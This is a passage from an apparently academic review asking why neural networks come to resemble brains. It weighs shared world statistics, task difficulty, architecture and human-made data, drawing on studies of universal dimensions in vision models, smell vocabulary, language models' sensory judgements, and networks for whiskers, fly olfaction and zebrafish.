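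*Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* reports a better-controlled comparison, which used one architecture and one kind of task. Networks trained to categorise varied objects or places predicted responses in category-selective regions better than a network trained only on faces. This result favours the shared-statistics explanation, because varied images expose a network to more of the world's regularities. But people chose which categories of picture to collect, so the comparison doesn't remove their influence.

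### What makes a dimension universal?

Mahner and colleagues asked which factors make networks resemble each other. They took 156 of their 162 vision models from Conwell's 2024 study, so the two studies are especially useful to compare.

They started from a table *S* of the similarities among the study's object images in each network's second-to-last layer, and approximated it by

$$S \approx WW^\top, \qquad W \ge 0$$

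Here *W* has one row per image and 50 columns, one for each dimension. Each entry gives the strength of a dimension in an image. One dimension might have high values for animals and values near zero for everything else. Since no value can be negative, two images can be similar only if they share dimensions.

To compare two networks, the researchers paired up their dimensions one to one so that the total agreement was as high as possible. The universality of dimension *k* is its average agreement with its partners in the other 161 networks:

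$$u_k = \frac{1}{161}\sum_{m'} \cos^2\!\left(w_k,\, w^{(m')}_{\pi(k)}\right)$$

The list *w*ₖ contains the values of dimension *k* for all the images, and π(*k*) is the matching dimension in network *m′*. The squared cosine is 1 if two lists are proportional and 0 if no image has a nonzero value in both. Unrelated lists of nonnegative numbers can overlap by chance, so the researchers also shuffled the images and corrected for the agreement that remained.

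The 8,100 resulting dimensions had universality scores from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of the same network typically agreed at 0.84, so even the most universal dimension reached only 64% of the possible maximum. Most networks contained both widely shared dimensions and ones that hardly appeared in other networks. The ranking of dimensions by universality stayed similar when the researchers used cluttered photographs instead of pictures centred on objects (a correlation of 0.81).

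Mahner and colleagues then looked for sets of networks that differed in only one factor. To test architecture, they compared 64 networks, all trained to classify ImageNet: 34 convolutional networks, 21 transformers, 6 MLP-mixers and 3 hybrids. Architecture had no statistically significant effect on universality. It accounted for an estimated 7% of the variation, but the confidence interval went up to 29%, so a moderate effect remains possible. Across the wider set of networks, universality was almost uncorrelated with size (0.08) and with ImageNet accuracy (−0.04).

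Task type had a clear effect among the 25 Taskonomy networks, which shared an architecture and training images but were trained on different tasks. It accounted for an estimated 60% of the variation among 23 of them; the researchers left out the other two because each had the only task of its type. Naming objects and scenes produced the most universal dimensions, followed by tasks about three-dimensional structure, and then by other geometric tasks and tasks about the flat image.

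All the Taskonomy networks had low universality, averaging between 0.05 and 0.12 for the different task types, compared with a median of 0.22 for all 162 models. Mahner and colleagues attribute this to the networks' narrow tasks. The training images could also be responsible, because they show only the insides of buildings. A network trained without images of animals would probably not develop the same dimensions as one trained with them.

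Two smaller comparisons of training tasks included too few networks to rule out an influence of the task. Among ten networks trained on ImageNet without labels, contrastive methods produced more universal dimensions than other methods. The difference was large but not significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.065). Among nine networks trained on another dataset, adding language to the training had no significant effect.

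Mahner and colleagues' results on training data look quite different from those of Raugel and colleagues. Six networks trained on the standard ImageNet were about as universal as six similar ones trained on a much larger version with about 21,000 categories. Seven CLIP models with the same architecture and training method, but trained on different web collections, also had similar scores, which varied significantly less than those of seven networks picked at random from the full set. Mahner and colleagues conclude that neither the amount of data nor the choice of collection substantially changed universality.

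### Why the two sets of results can both be right

The two studies changed the training images to different degrees. Mahner and colleagues compared two large collections of web images, whereas Raugel and colleagues replaced everyday scenes with satellite images and cells. Both results would make sense if most web collections contain the same broad range of objects and scenes. Swapping one for another would then have little effect, while removing everyday scenes would have a large one.

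They also measured different outcomes, universality in one case and brain similarity in the other. Chen and Bonner found that the two are linked, with a correlation of 0.74 between a model's universality and its success at predicting macaque recordings. But that correlation accounts for only about 55% of the variation between models, so a factor could still change brain similarity without changing universality.

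Raugel and colleagues found that increasing size raised the encoding score by only 0.011 among closely matched networks. An effect that small could go undetected in a set of 162 models that also differ in design, task and data. Larger networks could also predict the brain better by representing the same universal features more precisely, without sharing more of them with other networks.

Nearly all the matched comparisons of universality involved networks trained on pictures of human surroundings, and Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their models are biased towards tasks that people find useful. Measuring universality in the satellite and cell networks would help to separate the influence of the world from the influence of what people choose to photograph. If these networks shared many dimensions with the other models, and those dimensions also predicted brain activity, human selection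 would be a less likely source of the similarity.

*Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* used 23 of the Taskonomy networks to predict the responses of single neurons in V4. Since the networks had the same architecture and had learned from the same images, any difference in their representations came from the task. The study concluded that V4 is specialised towards semantic tasks, such as recognising objects and scenes, which is consistent with the universality results. Tasks therefore seem to affect both outcomes, but their difficulty may not be the reason, because semantic tasks also require the categories that people chose as labels.

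| Factor | Study | Effect | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Raugel and colleagues | Mean encoding score rose from 0.03 to 0.09 | Learning of some kind, over architecture alone |
| Size | Raugel and colleagues | Encoding score rose from 0.096 to 0.107 | Shared statistics, weakly |
| Type of training image | Raugel and colleagues | All three types helped, everyday images most | Shared statistics for the common gain; shared statistics or human-made data for the everyday advantage |
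| Architecture, at different amounts of data | Gokce and colleagues | Large differences in brain similarity with few images, small ones with many | Shared architecture, mainly when data are scarce |
| Architecture, objective and images in ready-made networks | Conwell's 2024 study, as summarised by Höfling and colleagues | Variety of images affected brain similarity most consistently | Shared statistics or human-made data |
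| Architecture, with the same training task and images | Mahner and colleagues | No reliable effect on universality | None directly; counts against shared architecture |
| Task, with the same architecture and images | Mahner and colleagues | Task type accounted for about 60% of the variation in universality | Task demands, possibly combined with human categories |
| Choice of web image collection | Mahner and colleagues | No substantial effect on universality | None, since people made all the collections |

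## What each explanation predicts for concepts people rarely put into words

Concepts that people rarely put into words offer another way to tell the explanations apart, because the human-data explanation is the only one in which the match between networks and brains depends directly on what people describe, photograph or label.

### Sensations, skills and hidden structure

A rarely articulated concept is a distinction that a brain or network can draw but people seldom name or describe. Some are common sensations, such as odours, textures and feelings inside the body. Most people can tell felt from rubber by touch, for example, but would struggle to describe the difference without naming the materials.

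Other concepts that people rarely put into words are skills. A cyclist stays upright without being able to say how, and people read faces in much the same way. Wnuk and Wodowski (2024), in *Culture shapes how we describe facial expressions*, quote Darwin's remark that nobody can clearly describe a sullen or sly expression, although many observers recognise both.

There is also structure that no human perceives unaided, such as the ultraviolet patterns on flowers or the Earth's magnetic field. Whichever explanation is right, the human brain has no sensory response to these things for a network to match, so a test would need recordings from a bee or a migratory bird. A language model can still learn many facts about such structure if people have written about it, as physicists have about magnetic fields in great detail.

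### How to measure articulation

Researchers measure how easily people can put something into words by its codability. In 1954 Roger Brown and Eric Lenneberg found that people name some colours faster, more briefly and with more agreement than others, and that these measures tend to go together. Agreement between speakers was the best single indicator. Majid, Roberts and colleagues (2018), in *Differential coding of perception in the world's languages*, therefore define codability as how consistently the speakers of a language name a thing:

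$$D = \frac{\sum_i n_i(n_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

*N* is the number of descriptions speakers give, and *nᵢ* is the number that use name *i*. *D* is the chance that two descriptions drawn at random use the same name. It is 1 if everyone uses the same name and 0 if everyone uses a different one.

In Majid's example in Quartz's *How well you can identify colors, sounds, and tastes*, nine people name a shade of green. If seven say "green", one says "teal" and one says "moss-colored", *D* is (7 × 6)/(9 × 8), or 0.58. If three people choose each name, *D* falls to 0.25.

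Majid and colleagues asked 313 speakers of 20 languages, including three sign languages, to name colours, shapes, sounds, textures, tastes and smells. On average, colours and tastes had the highest codability and smells the lowest, but the 20 languages produced 13 different rankings of the senses. In Umpila, spoken in Australia by the only hunter-gatherers in the sample, smells had the highest codability and shapes the lowest. Average codability for smells was 0.31 in Umpila and 0.10 in the other languages.

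The Jahai, who hunt and gather in the rainforests of the Malay Peninsula, have more than a dozen verbs for kinds of smell. One covers many flowers, ripe fruit, perfume, soap and the wood of *Aquilaria*, a tropical tree. Another covers petrol, smoke, bat droppings and the wood of wild mango. For *Odors are expressible in language* (2014), Majid and Burenhult asked ten Jahai men and ten American men to name 12 smells and 80 colours. The Jahai agreed on names for smells as much as they did on names for colours. The Americans agreed far less on names for smells, and their descriptions of smells were nearly five times as long as their descriptions of colours.

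The same smell can be easy to name in one language and hard in another, so English speakers' trouble naming smells doesn't come from a general limit of language or the human nose. This difference between languages is useful for testing the explanations.

Codability is only a rough guide to what a network can learn from text, though. Wnuk and Wodowski showed videos of facial expressions to speakers of Polish and of Maniq, a language of hunter-gatherers in Thailand. For basic emotions such as anger and fear, 78% of Polish speakers, on average, used the expected emotion word, compared with 27% of Maniq speakers. Yet emotional expressions were about equally codable in the two languages, partly because Polish speakers used many near-synonyms. A network could learn a lot about emotions from such a varied vocabulary, even though it lowers *D*. (Maniq speakers agreed more than Polish speakers when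 they named single facial movements, such as wrinkling the nose.)

High codability doesn't guarantee much training data. Only one of the ten Jahai men was fully literate, so the Jahai may name smells easily in conversation without leaving much text for a network to learn from. For the human-data explanation, codability therefore matters less than how often recorded words, pictures or labels distinguish one thing from another.

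Vocabulary also limits what a network can learn about smell from text. *The cross-linguistic comparison of perceptual strength norms* reports that people's ratings of how strongly they associate words with each sense were highest for vision and low for smell and taste, in both Korean and English. *Linguistic diversity in machine learning training data*, which compares English and Finnish captions for sounds, notes that languages have somewhat different resources for describing sensory experience. Networks trained on captions in different languages could therefore learn different distinctions from the same recordings.

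Researchers can also measure the codability of a network's own dimensions, such as those that Mahner and colleagues extracted from vision models. They can show people the images that score highest on a dimension and see whether people agree on a name for it.

### The smell of a particular wood

Suppose researchers record people's brain activity while they smell *Aquilaria* wood, wild mango wood, soap and petrol, and find that the responses follow the Jahai verbs, with *Aquilaria* similar to soap and mango wood similar to petrol. When would a network show the same pattern?

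According to the shared-statistics explanation, it needs enough data about the smells. The proof in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* assumes that a network learns exactly how often things occur together. A real network has to estimate this from examples, and its estimate will be rough if it has only a few. For two things *a* and *b*, the number of examples and the typical error are about

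$$n = N\,P(a,b)\,s(a,b), \qquad \text{relative error} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *N* is the number of events in the world, *P(a,b)* is the probability that an event involves both *a* and *b*, and *s(a,b)* is the probability that such an event ends up in the training data. If a network has its own chemical sensor, *s* is close to 1 for the events around it, but if it learns from human-made data, *s* depends on what people mention, photograph or label.

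Suppose that 100 out of a million events involve both *Aquilaria* wood and soap. A network with a sensor that registers all 100 can estimate how often the two occur together to within about 10%. If people write about only four of these events, a language model's error is about 50%. The shared-statistics explanation therefore predicts that the network's representation of a smell will match the brain's, whether or not the smell has a name, if the network has a suitable sensor and encounters the smell often enough.

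The human-data explanation gives *s* a larger role. If brains and networks match because both favour what people pay attention to, a sensor that registers everything would remove part of the cause, so the match should be weak even if the network has thousands of examples. For networks trained on human-made data, the match should weaken as people mention, photograph or label the smell less. A model trained on English text should match brains less closely than one trained on as much text in a language that names smells as the Jahai do.

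The task-difficulty explanation predicts a match only if success at the task depends on the distinction. A network that has to detect fire can ignore both woods, but one that has to identify woods in the dark has to tell them apart. The task also has to be hard. If one molecule is enough to distinguish the two woods, many different networks could solve the problem, and few of them would have to resemble a brain. Fewer networks should be able to recognise hundreds of smells in air that contains several at once.

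The Jahai have a verb for a bloody smell that they say attracts tigers. The task-difficulty explanation predicts that a network's representation of this smell will match the brain's more closely if the network has to avoid tigers, whether or not anyone gives it the word.

The architectural explanation also predicts that names make no difference, but it covers much less. Since wide random layers largely preserve the similarities between inputs, an untrained network with a chemical sensor should respond similarly to two woods that release nearly the same molecules, and a brain might too. But the network's design wouldn't make it associate *Aquilaria* with soap if they share few molecules. An untrained language model, whose word representations are random, wouldn't represent the smells at all.

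### Text, images and action

These predictions also depend on the kind of data the network learns from. A text-only model is a poor way to distinguish the shared-statistics explanation from the human-data explanation, because both predict a weak match for things people rarely mention. Under both explanations, the model could still learn something from indirect facts, such as the wood's uses or the chemicals it contains.

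Photographs show things their captions leave out, such as textures and slight changes of expression. If a network trained on images without labels still matched the brain on these features, words couldn't be the main reason for the match. But people choose what to photograph, and they photograph faces constantly, so the match could still come from human-made data. A network can learn from photographs what a wood looks like and where people keep it, but little about how it smells. Ordinary photographs also leave out the ultraviolet patterns that bees see.

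A system that learns by acting can receive data that nobody has described or photographed. A robot learning to walk gets signals from its joints and motors, and gravity acts on its body much as it does on an animal's. The shared-statistics explanation therefore predicts that the robot's representations of balance will partly match an animal's. The task-difficulty explanation also predicts a match if staying upright is hard enough that few solutions work. Under the architectural explanation, any match depends on what the robot's control network has in common with the animal's nervous system. The human-data explanation gives little reason to expect a match.

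The robot's goals also affect its data, because it goes towards some things and avoids others. If its goals resemble an animal's, it may collect similar data without any person selecting it. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* suggests that giving artificial systems bodies adds constraints and possibilities for action that may lead to different representations. A robot on wheels, for instance, would have less use for a walking animal's sense of balance.

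The table shows what each explanation, taken alone, predicts for the smell of *Aquilaria* wood.

| Explanation | Text-only model | Model trained on images | Acting system with a chemical sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared statistics | Weak match, from facts people wrote about the wood | Weak match, from how the wood looks and what surrounds it | Close match after enough encounters, with or without a name |
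| Task difficulty | Match only if predicting text requires the distinction | Little or no match, since visual tasks rarely require it | Close match if the system has to recognise many smells |
| Shared architecture | No match on smell | No match on smell | Match between smells with similar molecules, even before training |
| Human-made data | Weak match in English, closer with plenty of text that names smells | Weak match, depending on what people photograph with the wood | Weak match, unless people chose the samples or labelled them |

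The explanations' predictions differ most for the acting system. Even there, people may influence the result by building the sensor, setting the goals or writing the simulation in which it learns.

### Why a fading match would be hard to interpret

A weaker match for rarely named things wouldn't by itself support the human-data explanation, because people often encounter such things rarely too. Suppose a second smell occurs with soap in only four of the million events, and people write about all four. A language model then has four examples of this pair, the same number as for *Aquilaria* and soap, so its error is also about 50%. The *Aquilaria* examples are few because people left out most of the events. A chemical sensor would distinguish the two cases, since it would register 100 events for *Aquilaria* and only four for the second smell.

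Exposure and naming don't always go together, however. Majid and Burenhult note that all 12 of their test smells were familiar to the English speakers but not to the Jahai. Yet the Jahai largely agreed on names for the smells, while the English speakers agreed little.

People also tend to name what is useful to them. Majid and colleagues found that codability for sounds averaged 0.27 in communities with specialist musicians and 0.11 in those without. For shapes, it averaged 0.51 in communities that make patterned pottery and 0.20 in the others. If networks match brains less well on distinctions with low codability, this could be because few tasks depend on those distinctions, as the task-difficulty explanation predicts. These comparisons are correlations, though, and communities with formal schooling also had higher codability for shapes.

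Another difficulty is that many rarely named things reach only one sense. A footnote in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* notes that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour. Bosch and colleagues, by contrast, give the example of a solid obstacle, which an animal might detect by sight, touch, whiskers or echolocation. A network that lacks one of these senses could still learn about obstacles through another, but a network without smell has few other ways to learn about smells. Its poor match with brains on smells would then fit the shared-statistics explanation as well as the human-data explanation.

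Smells may also vary along many more dimensions than colours, so fitting a linear map for smell could require more recordings. Brain recordings can be noisier for one sense than for another. Researchers therefore need to compare each sense's scores with its own noise ceiling, and preferably compare named and unnamed distinctions within the same sense.

A match that persists for unnamed concepts can also be misleading, because human labels may still have helped to produce it. A network might learn an unnamed fur texture, for example, because it helps to identify cats, which people do name.

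Researchers could address several of these problems by changing only the words. They could train two networks on the same photographs with captions, after deleting every mention of texture from one network's captions and an equal number of unrelated words from the other's. If the network without texture words matched the brain less well on textures, the words probably contributed to the match. If it matched the brain just as well, the match wouldn't depend on people naming textures, though it could still depend on which photographs people took.

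## Evidence on things people rarely put into words

Most of the evidence on these predictions comes from people's behaviour or from networks alone. A few studies include brain recordings, mostly from animals.

### Dimensions that make sense to people

To find out what universal dimensions capture, Mahner and colleagues asked online participants to classify 1,059 dimensions from their vision models, some widely shared and some not, as semantic, visual, both, or neither. Semantic dimensions pick out a kind of thing, such as food or animals, and visual dimensions pick out a property, such as a colour or texture.

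Participants answered "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions but only 4% of the most universal ones. They rated 80% of the latter as semantic or both. The ratings were fairly rough, since a typical participant agreed with the majority on 67% of the dimensions, but rough ratings would tend to shrink a difference like this rather than create it.

The human-data explanation easily accounts for this. If networks learn from labels, captions and photographs that people made, they should converge on distinctions that people already draw. The data would not lead them all to the same unnamed distinctions, so those would vary from network to network.

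However, participants didn't have to name anything, so an unusual fur texture without a name would still count as visual if they noticed it. The share of purely visual dimensions stayed at roughly 16% across the whole range, so these dimensions were no more or less likely to be universal than others. We don't know how many of them have a common name.

The dimensions that people couldn't make sense of might also be noise. Mahner and colleagues' measure of category consistency gives a partial check. Their test set had 12 images of each of 1,854 kinds of object, and they calculated

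$$\eta^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{between}}}{SS_{\text{total}}}$$

This is the share of a dimension's variation that lies between kinds of object rather than between images of the same kind. A dimension that responded equally to every picture of a dog and to nothing else would score 1. Random values would average (1,854 − 1)/(22,248 − 1), or about 0.08. The least universal tenth of the dimensions scored about 0.29, so they seem to contain some real structure. The most universal tenth scored about 0.78.

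Some of the puzzling dimensions could also be mixtures of several sensible patterns, which participants may have failed to recognise because they saw them all at once. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't recover features that a network packs into the same units.

The choice of test images is a bigger problem. The images come from THINGS, a collection built around object categories, nearly all of which have ordinary names. The test could easily detect agreement between networks about dogs and chairs, but it had little chance of detecting agreement about, say, the way light falls through fog. The ranking of models by universality stayed similar on a second set of images, but those also showed objects.

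People may also name categories because the world already contains them. Animals share many features that furniture lacks, so a network could learn to tell them apart without using human vocabulary. Passi and colleagues' results support this, since people could usually recognise what the units in their network responded to, even though it learned without labels. Mahner and colleagues' brain recordings came from macaques, whose representations can't depend on having words for things.

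Finally, the participants were human, and people will probably find a network's representation meaningful if it is similar to the human brain's, whatever caused the similarity. The result therefore shows that people can make sense of most of what vision networks share, but not that names are the reason the networks share it.

### How language models rate sensory words

Language models are a useful comparison because they learn about most sensations only from what people write. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from four models. The study was behavioural and did not compare brain activity or activity inside the networks.

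The ratings covered 18 features. Seven were general, such as how pleasant a thing is or how easy it is to imagine. Six concerned the senses, including sensations inside the body, and five concerned actions with different parts of the body. For example, one rating was for how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and another was for how much they experience it through actions of the torso.

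Xu and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. They found no evidence that it did in 16 of 28 comparisons for general features, 4 of 24 for the senses, and 2 of 20 for bodily actions.

They also used representational similarity analysis on the ratings to see whether models and people treated the same words as alike. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were only slightly less similar to people on sensory features than on general ones, but much less similar on bodily actions. Google's PaLM and Gemini were much less similar to people on both sensory features and bodily actions than on general features.

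This pattern fits the idea that the match is weaker where people write less, but the size of the shortfall doesn't closely track how hard things are to name. GPT-4's largest shortfall among the senses was in hearing, at 1.11 standard deviations. Its shortfall was only 0.30 for smell and 0.05 for taste, although English speakers find smells especially hard to name. One reason may be that the task used words rather than smells, and a model can learn from text that people smell coffee without learning what coffee smells like.

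The result also doesn't help much in choosing between the shared-statistics and human-made-data explanations, since both predict a weak match on things that text covers poorly.

GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, so Xu and colleagues asked whether this had helped them with vision in particular. They first measured how strongly each feature was associated with vision in the human ratings. Ease of imagining scored 0.69, for instance, and taste scored 0.01. They then used this number, *v*, to predict how much more closely the newer model in each family matched people than the older, text-only one:

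$$z_{\text{newer}} - z_{\text{older}} = a + Bv, \qquad z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

Here *r* is the correlation between a model's ratings and people's, and *a* and *B* are constants fitted to the data. For the OpenAI models, *B* was 0.99, so ease of imagining should have gained 0.99 × 0.68, or 0.67, more than taste did, enough to raise a correlation from 0.30 to about 0.75. Association with vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement across features for the OpenAI models, but only 26% for the Google models, where *B* was 0.43.

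That seems to support the shared-statistics explanation, which says that a network needs the right kind of data. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides its training on images, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effect of the images. *B* is also based on only 18 features.

Size alone doesn't seem to close the gap between models and people. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), larger GPT models gave ratings closer to people's, but the ratings from all of them still differed from people's more than people's ratings differed from each other.

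A small amount of human feedback can close much of this gap, though. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) further trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on human ratings of 2,358 English words. This raised the correlation between the model's ratings and people's, measured by representational similarity analysis, from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English words to 0.577, so the model hadn't just memorised the ratings it was trained on.

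The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet training on them also improved the model's ratings of bodily actions, from 0.105 to 0.345. The model had probably already learned a good deal from text about how people use their bodies and senses, and the extra training taught it to use that information in its ratings. If so, Xu and colleagues' results may understate what their models had learned. But training on question-and-answer exercises about the senses helped far less, and taste improved only from 0.36 to 0.56 even with English ratings. Wu and colleagues suggest that taste ratings taught the model little because most words scored close to zero.

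### Colours, pitches and tastes from text alone

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, studied comparisons of sensations rather than ratings of words. They gave GPT models written descriptions of pairs of stimuli and asked how similar the two stimuli would be. They described each colour by a code for its amounts of red, green and blue, and each musical tone by its frequency. They then compared the models' answers with the judgements of people who had made the same comparisons, so this was also a study of behaviour.

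| Sense | Correlation between model and people | Reliability of people's judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | not measured |
| Colour | 0.84 | not measured |
| Consonants | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Taste | 0.54 | not measured |
| Timbre | 0.42 | not measured |

Timbre is the quality that makes a violin sound different from a flute playing the same note. Most people hear it easily but have few words for it, so its low score fits the prediction that the match between models and people weakens for concepts people rarely put into words. However, the score for consonants was also fairly low, even though it was close to the limit set by how consistently people judged them. Without knowing that limit for timbre and taste, we can't tell how much of their shortfall comes from the model.

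Western listeners hear two notes an octave apart as especially similar, even though notes in between are closer in pitch. The models' judgements showed the same jump in similarity at the octave. Marjieh and colleagues had collected the pitch data themselves, so the models couldn't have seen it during training. When the researchers shifted the frequencies slightly so that they no longer matched standard notes, GPT-4's judgements still correlated strongly with people's, at 0.95.

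Text about music discusses octaves at length, so the pitch result shows how much a network can learn from text about a sensation that people have described in detail. It is weaker evidence about sensations they haven't described.

Giving GPT-4 images of the colours didn't help, since its correlation with people was 0.77 with the images and 0.79 with only the colours' names. It did better on colour than the average of the older models, but the improvement was about the same for pitch and taste. Marjieh and colleagues conclude that better training on text was the likely reason. This fits poorly with Xu and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 improved most on vision-related features. The two studies used different tasks, and neither could add images to a model while keeping everything else about it the same.

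### A test on smells

Marjieh and colleagues didn't include smell, where the human-data explanation most clearly predicts that models trained mainly on English text will have difficulty. Makri, Minsky and colleagues (2026) have since tested language models on smell with 1,010 questions in *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models*. The questions included whether a molecule has a smell, which of two molecules is more pleasant, and which words describe a smell. The correct answers came from existing data on human smell and, for some questions, on smell receptors. The test measured whether models could answer correctly, not how they represent smells.

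The best of the 21 model set-ups, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 64.4%. On average, models scored about 7 percentage points higher when given a chemical's common name than when given a code for its structure. Makri and colleagues infer that the models rely mainly on associations between words. The code contains enough information to distinguish the two mirror-image forms of carvone, one of which smells of spearmint and the other of caraway, but people have written far more about the names than about the codes.

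Models did worst at judging how similar two mixtures smell. The best one scored 35% on questions with four possible answers. They relied mostly on how many molecules the mixtures shared. When two similar-smelling mixtures had many molecules in common, models were right about 85% of the time, but when they had few in common, accuracy fell to almost zero. In these latter cases, chemistry alone doesn't reliably predict the answer, and people rarely write it down. The failure fits the human-data explanation, but it also fits the shared-statistics explanation, because none of the models could smell anything.

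Makri and colleagues also translated the questions about descriptive words from English into 20 other languages. They pooled one model's answers (DeepSeek Reasoner's) across languages and scored them by the chance that a word that fits the smell receives more votes than one that doesn't. The score was 0.828 for all 21 languages and 0.778 for the best family of related languages. They take this as a sign that the model has learned different things about smell from different languages.

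That would support the prediction that a model's match with people depends on which language it learned from. But pooling 21 answers also averages out more random errors than pooling three or four, so repeating the question in English might also have helped. The languages did not include Jahai or Maniq. English gave the best results of any single language despite its poor vocabulary for smells, probably because there is so much English text.

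### What blind people know about how animals look

People born blind learn about the appearance of many things. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked blind and sighted people to order animals by size and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. Like the studies of language models, this one measured behaviour.

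Blind and sighted people agreed substantially, though not perfectly, on everything except colour. Kim, Elli and Bedny also measured how easily sighted people could put each property into words, and colour was the easiest. If blind people had learned mainly by remembering descriptions, such as that elephants are grey, they should have known most about colour, but they disagreed with sighted people about colour more than about any other property.

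Their other answers suggested that they had inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that a bat is a mammal that flies can guess that it has fur and a shape somewhat like a bird's. Colour is harder to infer this way, because closely related animals can have very different colours.

This counts against a simple version of the human-data explanation, in which a learner acquires a distinction only to the extent that people describe it. A language model could make the same kind of inference, since related facts about a thing limit what else could be true of it. But blind people also have touch, hearing and a body. Their success doesn't show how much a network could infer from text alone, or that the network's representations would match those in a sighted person's visual cortex.

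### Networks that touch

A stronger test of the human-data explanation is to train a network without text or photographs and compare it with an animal. Chung, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Optimized Convolutional Recurrent Networks Align with Tactile Processing in the Rodent Brain*, did this for whiskers, which mice use to feel the position, shape and texture of objects. They simulated a mouse's whiskers, moved 9,981 virtual objects past them and used the forces at the base of each whisker as the networks' only input.

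Some of the networks learned to name the object's category. Others learned without labels, for example by recognising that two altered versions of a recording came from the same contact. Chung and colleagues flipped the recordings, rotated them or ran them backwards, because the usual alterations to photographs, such as changing the colours, make little sense for touch.

This study used brain recordings, unlike the studies of language models. It compared 62 networks with 999 units recorded from 11 mice, in the part of the cortex that handles whisker signals. The best networks matched the mice's responses at least as well as one mouse's responses matched another's. Networks that were better at naming categories also matched the brain better, and networks that learned without labels could do equally well.

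The task-difficulty explanation predicts the link with performance. Chung and colleagues varied the objects' speed, height, angle and distance to make the task harder, citing the contravariance principle. But training without labels succeeded, which suggests that naming categories isn't essential. The regularities in how whiskers bend against solid surfaces may be enough if the network has to learn them from varied examples.

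The match rests on only six stimuli, because the mice felt two shapes at three distances. Six stimuli give 15 pairs to compare. If those pairs were independent, a correlation would need to exceed about 0.51 to be statistically significant, but they aren't independent, because each stimulus appears in five of them. Chung and colleagues also reported the best layer of each network. A network might score well just by registering how hard an object presses on the whiskers.

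Human influence was also present in the training data. The virtual objects came from a collection of 3D models in 117 categories, including cups, chairs, microwaves and trains. As in the studies of mouse vision, human interests are unlikely to explain the match, but the experiment doesn't show what a network would learn from the things a mouse actually touches.

### Networks that smell

Simulated smells can separate the effects of the task from those of the world's statistics even more clearly. In *Evolving the olfactory system with machine learning* (2021), Peter Wang and colleagues trained networks to sort odours into classes and compared the resulting connections with a fly's anatomy. The odours were arbitrary patterns of activity in the smell receptors, so the networks could not learn the statistics of real smells.

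Each smell-detecting neuron in a fly normally uses one type of receptor, and neurons with the same type send their signals to the same small cluster, called a glomerulus. The clusters connect to a much larger layer of neurons, called Kenyon cells, each of which receives a few seemingly random inputs. The trained networks developed both features. When they also had to learn which odours were good or bad, they developed a separate pathway for that.

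This is fairly good evidence that a task can produce a solution that resembles a biological one without natural data or human vocabulary. But the networks' layers followed the fly's layout, so part of the similarity was built in. Wang and colleagues also compared wiring, not responses to odours. Two systems with similar wiring could still differ in which smells they represent as similar, especially if only one of them had learned from real smells.

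### Networks that swim

In *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025) trained a network to control a simulated fish, so it learned by acting. They compared its behaviour and activity with those of larval zebrafish, which are transparent enough for researchers to record most of the brain at once. The recordings included about 130,000 neurons and 130,000 astrocytes, cells that support neurons and influence their activity.

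The comparison focused on what zebrafish do when swimming stops working. Experimenters hold the fish's head still and show it a moving pattern, which makes the fish sense that it is drifting backwards. The fish tries to swim, but the pattern doesn't respond. After a while it gives up, and later it tries again. Earlier experiments had shown that astrocytes build up a signal of failed attempts and then trigger the neurons that suppress swimming.

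Keller and colleagues gave their simulated fish no outside reward. Instead, it first learned to predict the effects of its movements in water where swimming works, and the researchers then froze this memory. In the new situation, the fish learned a second set of predictions, and its reward depended on how far the two disagreed:

$$\epsilon_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left[\omega_{\text{old}} \,\Vert\, \omega_{\text{new}}\right] \;\propto\; \lVert \mu_{\text{old}} - \mu_{\text{new}} \rVert^2$$

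Here ω is the probability the fish assigns to what it will see next, and μ is its best guess. The disagreement is large when the old memory predicts that a tail stroke will move the fish forward and the new memory predicts that nothing will happen. The reward depended on how the current disagreement compared with recent levels, and it led the simulated fish to switch between trying and giving up.

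The network accounted for nearly all the explainable variation in the recorded activity. Four standard drives for exploration, such as seeking surprise or novelty, didn't produce the same stable switching. Since the simulated fish had the same body and surroundings each time, its goal must have made the difference. This supports the task explanation in a broad sense, although the goal also changed what the fish experienced.

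The human-data explanation gives little reason to expect such a match, because the network learned from no text, photographs or labels. But the researchers used knowledge of zebrafish to build the simulation, and they designed the new drive to reproduce features of the animal's behaviour, including its habit of giving up. The drive is therefore a plausible account of what the fish's brain does, but we can't assume the resemblance emerged on its own. The match would be more convincing evidence if the drive also predicted brain activity in a situation that hadn't inspired its design.

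Yamins and Nayebi count both the touch and the zebrafish results among the successes of training networks on an animal's tasks. Nayebi helped supervise both studies, so confirmation from other laboratories would be valuable. The experiments on touch, smell and swimming make it unlikely that a network needs human-made data to resemble an animal's nervous system. They don't show how much such data contribute to the match between human brains and the large models trained on them.

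### Chess concepts that had no names

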